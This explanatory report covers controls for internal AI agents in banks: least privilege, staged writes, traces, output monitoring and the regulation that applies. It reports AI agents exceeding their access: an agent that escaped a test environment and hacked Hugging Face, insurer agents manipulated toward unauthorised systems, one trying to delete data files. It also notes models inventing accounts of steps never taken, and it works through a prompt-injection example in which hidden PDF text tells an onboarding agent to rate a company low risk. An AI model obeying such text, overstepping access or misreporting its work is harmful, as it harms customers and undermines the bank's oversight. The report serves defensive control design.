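# Permissions, tool-call logs and output monitoring for internal AI agents in banks

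## Internal workflow agents in banks and the controls on them

Banks have begun to use AI agents for internal work that staff used to do by hand, such as drafting management reports, comparing transactions with policy, writing code and entering new customers' details. An agent is a language model with software that runs it in a loop and lets it choose and call tools until it finishes a task. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial authorities, describes agents more loosely as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals.

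An AI agent with access to a bank's systems can mislead people with wrong answers, as a chatbot can, but it can also expose data or alter records. A bank that deploys one therefore has to decide what the agent may read and change, enforce those limits, record what it does and check whether its output is good enough to rely on.

### How an agent completes a task

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database on its own. The surrounding software provides tools, which are named functions such as a database query or a file update. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. The software runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again.

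Take one line of a monthly risk report, showing retail loans more than 90 days overdue at the end of October and the change since September. With invented figures, the task might run like this:

1. An analyst asks the agent to fill in the line. The software sends the model this instruction, the report template and descriptions of two tools. One tool queries the bank's risk database and the other writes to the draft report.
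2. The model outputs a tool call for the overdue balance on 31 October.
3. The software runs the query and returns the result, $412 million.
4. The model requests the same balance for 30 September, and the software returns $398 million.
5. The model outputs a tool call that writes "$412 million, up $14 million (3.5%)" to the draft.
6. The software saves the text and confirms it. The model tells the analyst that the line is ready and makes no further call, so the loop ends.

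Nobody scripted those steps. If the database had returned an error, the model could have tried a different query. Older automation lacks this flexibility. For payments, staff at BNY, a large US custody bank, had to script software robots through every screen. In *The making of a frontier firm*, Microsoft's case study of the bank, operations manager Rachel Lewis recalls that maintaining the robots amounted to a second job. BNY instead built an agent that reads a vendor's address on a cross-border payment and calls a mapping service to work out which country "York" is in. The agent then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review.

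The same flexibility makes an agent harder to control, because a bank cannot inspect every possible sequence of steps in advance. But the model can act only through the software around it, so the bank has a fixed place to intervene. Separate software can apply a policy check, which decides whether to allow, refuse or escalate a tool call before the function runs.

### Four example agents

Four agents serve as running examples. They are composites, not the products of any one bank.

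| Agent | What goes in | Systems it touches | What comes out | Who uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent | Report template, reporting date, last month's report | Risk and finance databases, draft-report folder | Draft figures and commentary | Managers and committees that set limits and budgets |
| Policy-check agent | A batch of transactions and the relevant policy | Payment or expense records, policy library, case queue | A pass or a flag for each transaction, with a reason | Compliance staff who investigate the flags |
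| Coding agent | A change request or fault report | Code repository, test environment | A proposed code change with test results | Engineers who review the change and release it |
| Onboarding agent | Application forms, identity documents, company records | Document store, screening tools, customer database | Extracted details entered in the customer's record | Onboarding staff, then credit and anti-money-laundering teams |

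(The policy-check agent is a worker that examines transactions. A policy check, in the sense above, is a control on the tool calls of any agent, including that one.)

The risks differ by agent. The report agent changes only a draft, but it reads widely, and its figures reach people who never see the queries behind them. If the policy-check agent wrongly passes a transaction, staff may never look at that transaction again. A mistake by the coding agent can run thousands of times once an engineer releases the code. The onboarding agent is probably the most exposed of the four, because it works from documents that outsiders wrote and changes a record that other departments depend on.

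### What banks have disclosed

BNY has described its agents in the most detail. It calls the larger ones "digital employees". In Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), its chief executive, Robin Vince, explained that the bank gives a bundle of agents a login and an email address so that it can work inside the bank's systems much as a person would. BNY had 134 digital employees in February 2026, alongside about 48,100 human staff, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's case study reports nearly 140, each with a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews output. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) dates the case study to May.

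That case study reports that payment validations now clear in under 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. However, Microsoft is a supplier to BNY, and it gives no error rate and no count of investigations before and after. The 80% drop is not a measure of accuracy, since a backlog can also shrink because staff close cases faster.

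Other disclosures describe agents similar to the examples. More than one in three BNY employees has built a custom agent on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, and Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* lists summarising risk reports among the uses. Citigroup's coding assistant performed 220,000 automated code reviews in the first quarter of 2025, according to the business school IMD, although reviewing code is a narrower job than writing it. Goldman Sachs has worked with engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on agents for trade accounting and for client vetting and onboarding. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes both as rules-based processes. The work was still "in the early stages" in February 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting,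 compliance roles*, which cites a CNBC interview with the bank's chief information officer.

Banks differ on how much an agent should do alone. Citi added agents to Stylus Workspaces, an internal platform that draws on the staff directory and project management tools (Citi, 2025). It began with a pilot for 5,000 employees (Constellation Research, *Citigroup AI agent pilot underway for 5,000 workers*). In April 2026 the bank introduced Arc, a platform on which its developers build agents for "specific, well-defined use cases" (Citi, *Introducing AI Agents*, 2026). JPMorganChase has given staff a personal agent called Employee Assistant. It also planned to introduce agents later in 2026 that work for hours without human intervention (InvestmentNews, *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input*, 2026). The bank's chief analytics officer spoke of "an hour or two" (Quartz,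 2026).

Wells Fargo and Bank of America have been more cautious. In 2025, Wells Fargo and Google Cloud announced that the bank would equip employees with agents. Finextra's *Wells Fargo enlists Google Cloud for agentic AI play* reported that some of these would triage and summarise queries about completed foreign exchange trades. But the bank had no near-term plans for fully autonomous agents without human oversight, according to EMARKETER. At Bank of America, technology chief Hari Gopalkrishnan has held back on systems that take autonomous actions. Kell (2026), in *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI*, reports that Gopalkrishnan thinks a rise in incidents of agents "going rogue" has justified this caution.

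Adoption is hard to measure reliably from these announcements. Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise in *An agentic bank?* taking adoption claims "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. BNY, for example, has fewer than 140 digital employees, but over 16,000 of its staff have built an agent on Eliza, if the share that Forrester reports applies to the whole workforce. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* lists agents, "AI solutions" and digital employees separately.

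Surveys have the same weakness, since respondents may be counting different things. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) cites a June 2026 KPMG survey that found 51% of banks piloting agents. EMARKETER's *BNY partners with Google Cloud on AI agents* cites an American Banker survey in which 18% of bankers said their bank was "actively deploying" agentic AI and 33% reported pilots. Vendors' figures need even more care. Anthropic says that the ten largest Fortune 500 banks use Claude, and PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) repeats the claim, but a bank can use a model to summarise documents without running any agents.

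There is also doubt about the benefits. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, told investors in 2025 that it was "very early to see any impact of any significance from AI", Banking Dive reported. American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* cites a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that companies would shut down 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027. The same article quotes Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America operations executive who now works with several banks. Every bank agent Chabria had seen had a defined job scope and ran under direct human supervision. The better-documented cases, such as BNY's payment agent, are real but narrow deployments that fit this description.

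### How a task can go wrong, and which control applies

A bank's decision to use an agent depends on more than the agent's capabilities. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, adds the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Four kinds of failure illustrate these concerns, and each calls for a different main control.

An agent may see data that it should not. If the report agent can query the entire customer database when it needs only monthly totals, a borrower's name could end up in commentary that goes to fifty managers. The control is a narrow read permission. Read permission lets an agent retrieve data from a system without changing it, and the rule of least privilege limits an agent's access to what its current task needs. Banks already apply this rule to employees, and Chabria names mapping agents' access as one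 of the challenges of managing agents.

Least privilege also requires systems to distinguish the agent from its user. If the report agent uses the analyst's login, it can see everything the analyst can see. A bank can instead create an agent identity, a unique account with its own credentials, as BNY does for its digital employees. A named person may then give the agent part of their own access for a particular task, which is called delegated authority.

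An agent may also change something that it should not. Write permission is authority to create, change, delete or send something outside the agent's own working space, so sending an email counts as a write. The model may make the error itself, or somebody may cause it deliberately. For example, an applicant could add a line of white text to a PDF that tells the reader to rate the company as low risk. The onboarding agent's model receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one continuous text, and it cannot reliably tell which of them it should obey. If it follows the hidden line, the applicant has carried out a successful prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document or tool result as an instruction although nobody with authority gave it.

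Least privilege limits the damage, because an agent without write permission for risk ratings cannot change one, whatever the PDF contains. Where the agent needs to write, the bank can require a staged write, in which the software holds the proposed change apart from the live record until a person or a fixed check releases it. Almazora reports a comparable control at UBS, where agents can execute trades and money transfers only after a financial adviser approves the transaction.

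Approval of this kind applies segregation of duties, the principle that whoever prepares a change may not also approve it. Banks call the two roles maker and checker. Chabria knows of one bank that is considering agents for "four eyes" checks, which require two people to approve something such as a high-value payment. Such a bank should ask how independent the second check would be, because if maker and checker are both agents that run on the same model and read the same PDF, a line hidden in the PDF may get past both.

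Sometimes an agent's work is sound but nobody can show how the agent did it. A manager who questions the $412 million in December needs to know which query produced it, on which date and from which version of the data. The finished report does not contain that information. If asked, the model may generate a convincing account of steps it never took, so its answer cannot replace a record. The control is a trace, the linked record of all model calls, tool calls, policy checks and approvals in one task. A provenance record adds the source, version, time and transformations behind each figure. Citi promises that every agent on Arc will be "monitored, auditable and governed", and employees can watch an agent's behaviour and stop its tasks, according to Axios' *Citi moves into agentic AI* (2026). Being able to stop an agent helps only while a task is running, so the bank still needs the trace for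 a dispute two months later.

A plausible error is the hardest failure to notice. Suppose the report agent queries loans more than 90 days overdue but omits one loan category, and reports an incomplete total of $372 million. The agent had permission to run the query, the trace is complete and the sentence reads well. A risk committee sees an apparent fall in overdue loans and relaxes a lending limit. This is a downstream decision, meaning a later decision by a person or system that relies on an agent's output.

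Permissions cannot catch such an error, so the bank has to monitor the agent's outputs by comparing them with source data or having experts grade a sample. It may also use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's or agent's work. BNY's supervisors watch a dashboard of processed volume, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. Approval outcomes are useful but imperfect evidence of quality. By Microsoft's account, BNY's reviewers sent back some of the payment agent's responses out of habit from the old way of working, not because the responses were wrong. Reviewers in a hurry could also approve responses that are wrong.

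### Who is responsible for the controls

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three groups, called the three lines of defence. The business unit that uses an agent is responsible for the risks of the agent's work. Risk and compliance staff set standards and challenge the business unit's decisions. Internal audit, which reports separately from both, tests whether the controls work as management believes they do.

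For the onboarding agent, the head of onboarding would decide which tasks to hand over, name a supervisor and be accountable for the resulting customer records. Compliance would set the conditions, such as a rule that no agent may release its own change to a risk rating, and could refuse a deployment that does not meet them. Months later, an auditor might pick fifty customer records, pull the trace for each, and check that a person with the right authority approved the change before it took effect.

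## What supervisors and laws expect of banks

Supervisors in several countries have written about AI agents, but mostly in non-binding guidance. The laws that bind banks are more general, and few mention agents. A bank therefore has to work out how ordinary duties on access, record-keeping and internal control apply to software that chooses its own steps.

### The United States

On 17 April 2026, US supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that banks had long used as a template for testing and monitoring models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance through Bulletin 2026-13.

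The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and much of an agent's work would not fit that definition well anyway. The coding agent, for example, produces code. But a conventional statistical model presumably stays in scope when an agent calls it as a tool, so if the onboarding agent requests a score from the bank's credit model, the guidance would cover the credit model but not the agent.

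The guidance's exclusion of agents mainly leaves banks without a template to follow, rather than relieving them of a legal duty. The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that non-compliance with it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

The binding duties come from two sets of guidelines. The Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness call for internal controls, information systems and internal audit suited to a bank's size and activities. To protect customer information, the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards require a bank to consider access controls, dual control, segregation of duties and monitoring for intrusions, and to adopt the measures that suit its risks. Although both sets are called guidelines, supervisors can order a bank that falls short to correct the problem.

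Neither set depends on whether a person or a program opens the customer's record. If the report agent exposes borrowers' names, the bank cannot use SR 26-2's exclusion of agents as a defense.

The agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and creates no duties, so any new guidance on agents would have to come later.

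Many large banks own broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their clients. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025 by FINRA, the industry body that oversees these firms, lists risks of AI agents, including agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the authority the user intended, and multi-step work that is hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms monitor what agents can access, track their actions and decisions, restrict their behaviour and decide where a person should step in. FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology its members use, and the report adds no new duties.

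### Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that institutions should meet the first part of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The first part covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers lifecycle controls and staff capability. A bank could therefore have policies and a responsible committee for its onboarding agent a year before MAS expects the detailed controls.

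Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) hold banks responsible for their AI even where a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS guidelines are not law, and breaching them is not an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses a bank's risk. MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents. It has also worked with the industry on SAFR, a proposed framework for controlling agents as they run (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026).

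More specific advice on access comes from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from July, suggests these measures:

- a unique identity for each agent, with least privilege and credentials that expire quickly
- an allow-list of tools, with approval checkpoints for high-impact actions
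- logs of the agent's activity and tool use, which staff review
- periodic checks that the agent still needs its access.

The bulletin also warns that shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability. If the report agent works under an analyst's login, the database log will record the agent's queries under the analyst's name, even though the analyst never saw them. OSFI also advises banks to treat AI-generated material as an input to a decision and to document how it informed the outcome.

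Institutions "can consider" these measures, so a bank may choose others. However, OSFI links them to guidelines it already applies on technology risk, operational resilience and third parties. Its revised model risk guideline, E-23, takes effect in May 2027 and covers AI models, which sets Canada apart from the United States.

In its 2019 *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, which predate today's agents, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asks banks to keep audit logs and documentation so that staff can investigate when an AI application produces an unexpected result. According to the Financial Stability Board, the authority launched a sandbox for generative AI in 2024, where banks can test uses with supervisory guidance.

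### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has its own model risk principles, known as SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. They define a model more broadly than the US guidance does and do not exclude generative AI. The principles are supervisory expectations, which are weaker than rules, but supervisors are likely to question a bank that ignores them.

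The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under that regime, a named senior manager is responsible for each main area of a bank's business, including work an agent does there.

This emphasis on accountability partly explains why some officials are wary of relying on a person to check each output. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important.

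### The European Union

The two EU laws that matter most here are the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks' information technology in general, and the AI Act, whose strictest requirements apply to particular uses of AI.

**DORA**, an EU law, has applied to banks since 17 January 2025. It has no section on AI, so its rules for other systems also apply to agents. A bank must limit access to data and systems to what approved functions need, detect unusual activity, control software changes and record technology incidents. If the agent runs on another company's model, the bank may also have to apply DORA's rules on technology suppliers, which include keeping a register of contracts.

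Under the more detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, banks must grant access rights by least privilege and limit shared accounts so that they can identify who did what. They must review access at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. They must also choose which events to log and protect the logs from tampering. The rules on unique identities were written for employees and suppliers' staff, so banks have to decide how to apply them to an agent with its own account.

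**The AI Act.** Most internal agents will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category, but the onboarding agent could fall within it. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, such as an agent that rates an individual's ability to repay a loan. This entry does not cover agents that only rate companies or copy applicants' addresses into a database. The Act also exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

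The policy-check agent is less obviously high-risk. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so checking payments for fraud would not normally make the agent high-risk. But the Act also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, so an agent that checks staff expenses might qualify if managers use its flags to judge individual employees.

The report and coding agents would not ordinarily qualify as high-risk. But the coding agent could help write a high-risk system, such as software that scores loan applicants, and the Act would then apply to that software.

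Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It does not mention tool calls, but an agent's log would be of little use for these purposes without them.

Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and Article 26 to deployers, who use it. A bank that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. As deployers, they must also assign human oversight to competent people and monitor the system's operation.

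These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses described above. The date for AI in certain regulated products is now 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The delay does not affect DORA, so a bank cannot postpone access controls or logging until the AI Act's duties begin.

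EU banking supervisors have not issued separate rules for AI agents. The European Banking Authority, which develops common standards for EU banks, compared the AI Act with banking law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, included banks' use of AI, particularly generative AI, in its supervisory priorities for 2026–28.

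### How long banks must keep records

Of these texts, only the AI Act sets a fixed retention period for an agent's trace, and only for high-risk systems. Under DORA, the bank decides how long to keep technology logs, but it must consider why it recorded the events and the results of its risk assessment. In other cases, the period depends on what the trace records.

For the onboarding agent, the relevant retention periods are much longer than six months. US rules require a bank to keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, and its record of how it verified the customer's identity for five years after making that record. EU and UK anti-money-laundering laws generally require banks to keep records of customer checks for five years after the relationship ends. If part of an agent's trace is the only evidence of how the bank verified a customer, the bank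 should keep that part for as long as these rules require.

US broker-dealers must keep many records for three or six years, depending on the type. FINRA requires six years where no other rule sets a period. The AI Act's ten-year retention period applies to the technical documentation for a high-risk system, not its logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a bank that kept every record for the longest retention period could break the law. An onboarding trace, for example, may contain passport details. A bank therefore needs to set retention periods by type of record, and may have to separate the evidence of a check from the copied documents stored with it.

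### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

The most complete international text on agents comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Its June 2026 draft contained 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which the FSB described as a menu for institutions to adapt to their size and risks.

The Financial Stability Board recommended least privilege for agents and any sub-agents they use. It also recommended individual identifiers, a list of actions that are off limits or need approval, and limits on agents' contact with other systems until the bank is confident it is safe.

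The draft was more specific about records than most national guidance. It called for banks to document an agent's important intermediate steps, including the tools and data it used, its reasoning at each autonomous decision and how it interpreted success. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the software's record of the model's tool calls.

The FSB also asked banks to watch for patterns of tool access that suggest misuse or a gradual widening of the agent's role. For example, the report agent might need monthly totals but start requesting individual customers' records. Its report could still be correct, so a bank that reviewed only the output would miss the problem. The draft therefore suggested regularly assessing an agent's actions as well as its output.

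Some banks already keep the information needed to monitor AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes inventories that list each agent's identifier, tools, components and guardrails. Some banks that reuse an agent for several purposes "certify" it for use within defined boundaries, which they record in the inventory. Other banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. The FSB does not name the banks or show whether certification reduces errors.

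The final report came out on 15 October 2026 and took a firmer line on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the FSB now wants clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. Policymakers took this position partly because they were concerned about a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

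The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a new employee who finds the payroll database open will usually understand that it is off limits, but a bank should not count on an agent to infer the same.

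Other revisions concern documentation, transparency and third parties, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The report also includes a case study from a large life insurer, where tests found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. These results support placing access limits outside the model, although one company's tests cannot show how common such behaviour is.

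The 12 practices remain voluntary. In the draft, the Financial Stability Board strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them, but warned that adopting them does not release a bank from its duties under local law.

### Industry replies and the case for firmer rules

Comments on the draft closed on 22 July 2026. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists the respondents, including banking associations, insurers' groups and the AI Standards Lab.

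JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* accepts most of what the consultation proposed and supports records that distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and other software. The bank also wants to be able to reconstruct who authorised an important action and how authority passed from one agent to another. It argues that checks before deployment may not be enough for higher-risk agents, because some behaviour appears only when the agent runs. For these agents, it says firms should consider authorising or blocking an action before it takes effect.

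JPMorgan Chase rejected the "synthetic employees" framing and asked for attention to attribution and accountability instead, though it accepted that some controls resemble those for staff. It pointed out that an agent may act under its own identity, on behalf of a person or as a privileged part of a system, and that each arrangement has different consequences for authorisation and accountability.

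JPMorgan's main reservation was about how specific the guidance should be, and it asked the FSB not to require the same controls for every agent. It preferred illustrative practices to fixed technical requirements. It would decide where an agent must stop and ask based on the action's consequences, how easily someone can reverse it, how sensitive it is and whom it affects outside the bank. By that test, saving a draft report needs less scrutiny than changing a customer's risk rating.

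This position is partly self-interested, since JPMorgan Chase would have to comply with any stricter rules. The bank was less supportive of flexibility for its suppliers, and wanted policymakers to set expectations that third parties maintain minimum controls and give customers enough information. The request is reasonable, because a bank cannot test what a vendor conceals, but it shows that the bank sees a use for firm minimum standards.

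Trade associations also replied. GFMA (2026), which represents the industry through SIFMA in the United States, AFME in Europe and ASIFMA in Asia, welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership. JPMorgan told the FSB that it supported many of the trade associations' comments and requests for clarification. Respondents to Singapore's consultation shared the bank's preference for flexibility. Tan notes that MAS reported "strong support" for principles that adjust to risk.

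In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee argued that the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

Chipo P, an individual respondent to the FSB, made the narrower complaint that the draft failed to address the boundary between an agent and the live systems it can act on. This criticism goes too far, since the draft covered least privilege, prohibited actions and limits on connections. But it left banks to decide when those limits are strict enough.

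The weakness of flexible guidance is that two banks could both claim to follow it even if one lets its onboarding agent change risk ratings directly and the other holds every change for approval. JPMorgan Chase acknowledges that many practices are new and that firms do not apply them uniformly, so supervisors have no settled norm to compare the two banks against.

Detailed technical rules could also lock banks into today's tools. It would be better for supervisors to require a few outcomes and let banks choose the methods. For example, supervisors could require every bank to show which agent changed a record and under whose authority, but let the bank decide how to collect the evidence. JPMorgan's description of its own controls suggests that a large bank could meet such a requirement. Smaller banks might depend more on their vendors.

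### The main texts compared

| Topic | Text | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk | SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Non-binding; excludes agents | 17 April 2026 |
| US customer data | Interagency information security guidelines | Enforceable; no specific mention of agents | In force |
| US broker-dealers | FINRA oversight report | No new duties; existing rules bind | December 2025 |
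| Singapore AI risk | MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations, not law | In phases from 7 October 2027 |
| Canadian agent access and logs | OSFI bulletin | Optional measures linked to existing guidelines | July 2026 |
| Hong Kong AI audit logs | High-level Principles | Supervisory guidance | 2019 |
| UK model risk | SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | May 2024 |
| EU technology risk | DORA | Binding | 17 January 2025 |
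| EU high-risk AI | AI Act | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| International practice on agents | FSB sound practices | Voluntary | 15 October 2026 |

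## Deciding what an agent may read and write

Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, but the bank has to work out what those are, starting with the task. It lists the steps of the task and the tools each step needs, labels each tool by its effect, limits the arguments the tool accepts and the data it can reach, and removes any permissions the task doesn't need.

Business systems usually offer many more functions than one task requires. If a bank starts from the agent's task instead of the system's full list of functions, it has to justify each function it grants rather than each one it removes.

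### From a task to a list of permissions

Suppose a small company applies for an account. The onboarding agent's task might have five steps:

1. Open the application form and the attached documents.
2. Extract the company's name, registration number, address and directors.
3. Look up the registration number in the official company register.
4. Screen the directors' names against sanctions lists.
5. Enter the details for an onboarding officer to check.

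Most of these steps need one tool. Step 2 needs none, because the model can extract the details from text it already has. Step 5 needs a function that updates a customer's record, but the customer database may also offer functions to search all customers, merge records, export data and delete a customer.

The bank then labels each tool by its effect:

| Effect | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
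| Read | Retrieves data and changes nothing | Query October's overdue balance |
| Compute | Processes data in isolation and leaves no lasting change | Run tests on a piece of code |
| Draft | Saves work in the agent's own working space | Write a paragraph of a draft report |
| Staged write | Proposes a change and holds it apart from the live record | Enter an address in a staging record |
| Reversible write | Changes a live record in a way that staff can undo | Add a flag to a case queue |
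| Irreversible or external action | Makes a change that nobody can undo, or sends something outside the bank | Email an applicant |

The order reflects two risk factors in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA): whether an agent can change data as well as read it, and how easily someone can reverse the change. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an email it sent to an outsider.

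A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it should be labelled read or write. Looking up a company in the register seems to be a read, but if an outside firm runs the lookup service, that firm learns from the query who is applying to the bank. The bank could avoid this disclosure by searching its own copy of the register. A screening tool that opens an investigation whenever it finds a match is a write, even if the developers called it "check_name".

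Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorted its own IT support tickets in a similar way before letting an agent handle them. According to IMDA, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

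Dayos put requests for access in the first group because it considered such actions fully reversible. That would be risky in a bank, because an administrator can withdraw someone's access to a file but can't make the person forget what they have already read. A bank should therefore treat access to confidential data as hard to reverse.

Once the labels are in place, the bank narrows each tool. The database's ordinary update function might accept any customer number and any field. For step 5, the bank can replace it with a function that accepts only the current application's number and the fields from step 2, and writes to a staging record. The agent then has no use for the search, merge, export and delete functions, so the bank removes them. If nobody can name the step that needs a function, the agent should not have it. The bank can later use its logs to find permissions the agent never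 uses.

### Five levels of narrowing

The broadest choice is which tools to give the model. The report agent needs tools to query the risk database and write to the draft folder, but it doesn't need an email tool. If the software contains no email tool for this agent, any call to one will fail.

The bank can also limit which tools the agent may call at each step. The onboarding agent does not need to write anything while it is still opening documents, so the software can withhold the staging tool until step 5. A hidden instruction in a PDF then cannot trigger an early write, although it could still corrupt the details the agent enters later.

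Limits on arguments control what an agent can do with a tool it is allowed to call. For example, the policy-check agent may retrieve a transaction by its number, but only if that number is in the current batch. The coding agent may save code only to a branch (a separate copy of the code) that the bank has created for the current change request.

A fourth level is how much data a query returns. The report agent's query can return one total for each loan category instead of a row for each borrower. If a category contains only one borrower, though, the total reveals that borrower's balance, so the query tool could refuse to return totals for fewer than, say, ten borrowers.

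Finally, the bank has to decide which permissions an agent passes on to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts to do part of its work. For example, the coding agent might start a sub-agent to summarise a long test log. The sub-agent only needs to read that log, but if the software gives it the coding agent's permissions, it can also change code.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a well-formed system as one in which authority only shrinks as it passes down such a chain. IMDA recommends a similar limit at the top of the chain, where people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Otherwise, an analyst who is not allowed to open payroll data could ask the report agent to open it.

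### Permissions for the four example agents

The table below applies the method to the four example agents. The last column lists functions each agent has no tool for, so a mistaken or manipulated model cannot call them.

| Agent | May read | May compute or draft | May write | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent | Monthly totals for the reporting month and the month before; last month's report | Calculate changes; draft figures and commentary in the draft-report folder | Nothing outside the draft folder | Open borrowers' records, change source data, send or publish the report |
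| Policy-check agent | Transactions in the current batch; the policy in force | Compare each transaction with the policy; draft a reason | A pass or flag in the case queue (reversible write) | Close a case, edit a transaction or policy, release or block a payment |
| Coding agent | The code repository named in the request; artificial test data | Run tests in an isolated environment | Code on its own branch (staged write) | Merge the branch into the main code, deploy it, read production data or credentials |
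| Onboarding agent | Documents for one application; company register; screening results | Extract and compare details | A staging record for that application (staged write) | Set a risk rating, change the live record, accept the customer, contact the applicant |

The policy-check agent shows a limit of the effect scale. Staff can reverse either a pass or a flag, but a flag leads someone to look at the transaction, while a pass may mean that nobody does. The bank might let the agent record flags directly and stage passes for transactions above a certain value.

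Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents similar to the onboarding agent to help establish how a customer became wealthy. According to IMDA, the agents read documents such as tax submissions and dividend statements and draft a memo for staff. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no credit, onboarding or risk decisions. IMDA's case study does not report how often the drafts contain errors, but it shows that a bank can get some use from an agent that has no authority over the outcome.

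### Why read access needs limits

Granting read access freely is risky even though reading changes nothing, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Data that an agent reads may end up in its trace and its draft. If an outside supplier runs the model, the data leave the bank's systems as soon as the agent reads them.

Customer confidentiality is the most obvious concern. Surapani and colleagues treat every read, even a low-risk one, as an action that needs authorisation.

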